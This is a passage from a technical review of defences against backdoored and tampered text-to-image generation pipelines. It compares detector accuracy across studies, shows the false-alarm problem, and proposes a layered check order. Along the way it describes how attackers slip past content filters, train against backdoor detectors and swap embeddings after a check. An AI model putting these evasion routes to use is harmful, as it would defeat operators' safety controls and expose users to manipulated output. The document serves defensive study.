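### Conflicting results and false alarms

A detector's published figures depend heavily on who ran the test. The table compares AUCs for EvilEdit. NaviT2I measures how each word changes activity inside the network. UFID, the only detector that needs no access to the model's internals, generates pictures from 15 variations of a prompt and flags the prompt if the pictures are too similar. This takes 47 seconds.

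| Detector | DAA study | SET study | NDDL study |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 53% | 49% | 62% |
| T2IShield, better result | 64% | 45% | 86% |
| NaviT2I | Not tested | 71% | 96% |
| DAA-S | 80% | 77% | Not tested |
| SET | Not tested | 83% | Not tested |
| NDDL | Not tested | Not tested | 99% |

Each team's detector comes first in that team's own study. T2IShield is worse than guessing in one study and looks quite good in another. The studies used different prompts and triggers, and the NDDL tests ran on Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of 1.4, but nobody has shown that these differences explain the gap. None of the other studies has tested NDDL, so only one team's experiments show it in the lead.

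Triggers would also be much rarer in a live service than in these test sets, where half the prompts contained one. Suppose a detector finds 98% of triggers and wrongly flags 1% of normal prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger, a million requests produce 98 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Roughly one alarm in 100 is then real, so blocking every flagged prompt would mostly affect customers whose prompts contain no trigger.

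All these studies looked for backdoors in models, and none tested an embedding that someone altered between a clean encoder and a clean generator. A long blended row might dominate attention much as a trigger does. But if an attacker replaces the whole embedding with that of another ordinary prompt, the generator should behave normally, leaving nothing unusual for the detector to find.

### Reading the meaning of an embedding

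Some safety filters check what an embedding describes. GuardT2I, from 2024, uses a language model to turn the embedding back into text, then searches that text for forbidden words and compares it with the user's prompt. Latent Guard, also from 2024, adds a small trained network to the text encoder and measures how close a prompt is to each item on a list of forbidden concepts. SafeGuider, from 2025, classifies a prompt as safe or unsafe using the embedding's row for the end marker.

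Developers built and tested all three checks against harmful prompts that a user might type, including disguised ones. The checks' accuracy on embeddings altered in transit is therefore unknown, although their designs suggest what to expect.

GuardT2I's comparison of the recovered text with the prompt is the most promising feature. If the user asked for a boy with a kite and the recovered text mentioned a knife, the mismatch would show even if "knife" were not a forbidden word. But a faint change of mood might be lost when the language model converts the embedding to text. Latent Guard could recognise a politician only if the operator had put that person on the list. SafeGuider would miss a FameBias blend because that attack leaves the end marker's row unchanged.

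These filters also have to check the embedding that the generator receives. A filter that encodes the prompt separately and checks its own result will pass a harmless prompt even if the embedding sent to the generator has been altered. For a model with several encoders, the filter would have to cover all of their outputs.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) studies a related weakness called the filter-generator discrepancy. A filter and a generator may split the same prompt into different tokens or give it different meanings, so a prompt can pass the filter and still produce forbidden content. For example, a filter might judge a long prompt by an ending that the generator's tokeniser cuts off. The study's attack searches for such prompts on substitute models, without querying the target. It outperformed earlier methods on six pipelines and a commercial online service. The study recommends designing the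 filter and generator together, for instance by aligning how they represent text. A filter that reads the generator's own embedding partly achieves this.

Even an accurate embedding can produce a picture that seems unrelated to the prompt. In *Misalignment Attack on Text-to-Image Models via Text Embedding Optimization and Inversion*, Du, Liu and Zhou (2025) look for an embedding that produces a chosen picture, then convert it into words that avoid a filter's blocked terms. The attacker submits those words as an ordinary prompt and changes nothing in transit. Re-encoding the prompt would produce a matching embedding, because the original was computed from the same words.

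### Comparing the picture with the prompt

The operator can make a final check after generation by comparing the finished picture with a trusted copy of the prompt. A CLIP model can score how well they match, or a vision model can answer questions such as "Is there a boy with a kite?" This check covers the whole pipeline, including the generator and decoder. It takes little time, but the service has already done the computation to generate the picture.

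Automatic judges are good at recognising a known target. Chew and colleagues had three people judge whether each of 200 pictures generated with PEPPER showed the attacker's target. CLIP matched the majority verdict in 99.0% of cases and GPT-4o in 98.5%. An operator has a harder task because it doesn't know the attacker's target. It can only check whether the picture fits the prompt, and an unrelated scene will usually fail that check.

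A subtle bias passes because many different pictures fit the same prompt equally well. In a simplified example with three dimensions, let the prompt be p = (1, 0, 0), the normal picture v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the biased picture v′ = (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). All three vectors have length 1. The match scores are

cos(p, v) = 0.6 and cos(p, v′) = 0.6

The cosine similarity between the two pictures is only 0.74. The match score stayed the same because the bias moved the picture in a direction that the prompt does not specify. A gloomy picnic can therefore pass as a picnic, and a Pepsi can pass as "a cola", and no threshold on the match score would catch either one.

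An operator can find such changes by generating a random sample of requests again on a trusted system, with the same starting noise and settings, and comparing each new picture with the original. The two should be nearly identical. Repeating 1% of requests adds about 1% to the computation needed for generation. This check catches a bias that affects many customers, but probably not one aimed at a single request. It also misses a backdoor that is in the trusted system's files, because both systems then produce the same altered picture.

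### When the attacker knows the check

An attacker who knows how a detector works can design around it. The DAA paper tested this by changing EvilEdit so that it left the end marker out of its calculation. The attack's success rate fell from 80% to 56%, while DAA-S's AUC for detecting the successful attempts fell only from 86% to 83%. The change weakened the attack more than the detection, but this was a single test, run by the people who built the detector. The NDDL tests did not include an attacker who knew about the detector.

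IBA hides its trigger in the sentence structure, and its training also penalises the unusual internal patterns that earlier detectors relied on. T2IShield works well against Rickrolling but missed nearly all of IBA's triggers at its usual threshold. Newer detectors may fail in the same way once attackers train against them.

Knowing the threshold helps an attacker less against re-encoding than against a detector that has learned what normal attention looks like, because re-encoding limits how far the attacker can move each row of the embedding and the detector does not. With a 1% limit on relative error, each row can move by at most 1% of its length, which may be too little to change the picture visibly. A cosine limit of 0.99 is much looser, since it allows a sideways shift of 14%.

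An intruder can also replace the embedding after the detector has finished. If DAA approves a generation after six of 50 steps, the intruder can make the replacement at the seventh. The layout may still be changeable then, because in tests of the NIRVANA cache the generator settled it over the first 20% of the steps. Hashing the embedding before every step prevents this replacement. An intruder who controls the generator's process can disable both the hash and the detector, so the operator should run whatever checks it can on a separate machine.

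### An order for combining the checks

An operator could start with the cheap, exact checks and use the expensive or unreliable ones only where the earlier ones leave doubt:

1. When the embedding arrives, the software verifies its authentication code, shape and row lengths.
2. A trusted encoder then encodes the same prompt, and the software compares the two embeddings row by row. If they differ, the service uses the trusted embedding and alerts the operator. A service without enough memory for every request can check a random sample.
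3. A content filter reads the embedding that passed, so that the filter and the generator work from the same data.
4. During the first six steps, a detector such as DAA looks for backdoors that the second step cannot find because they are in both copies of the encoder or in the generator.
5. If the detector raises an alarm, the service rewords the prompt and starts again. Most alarms will be false, but those customers still get a picture, and everyone else keeps their own wording.
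6. After generation, the software compares the picture with the prompt, and a trusted system repeats a small random sample from the same starting noise.
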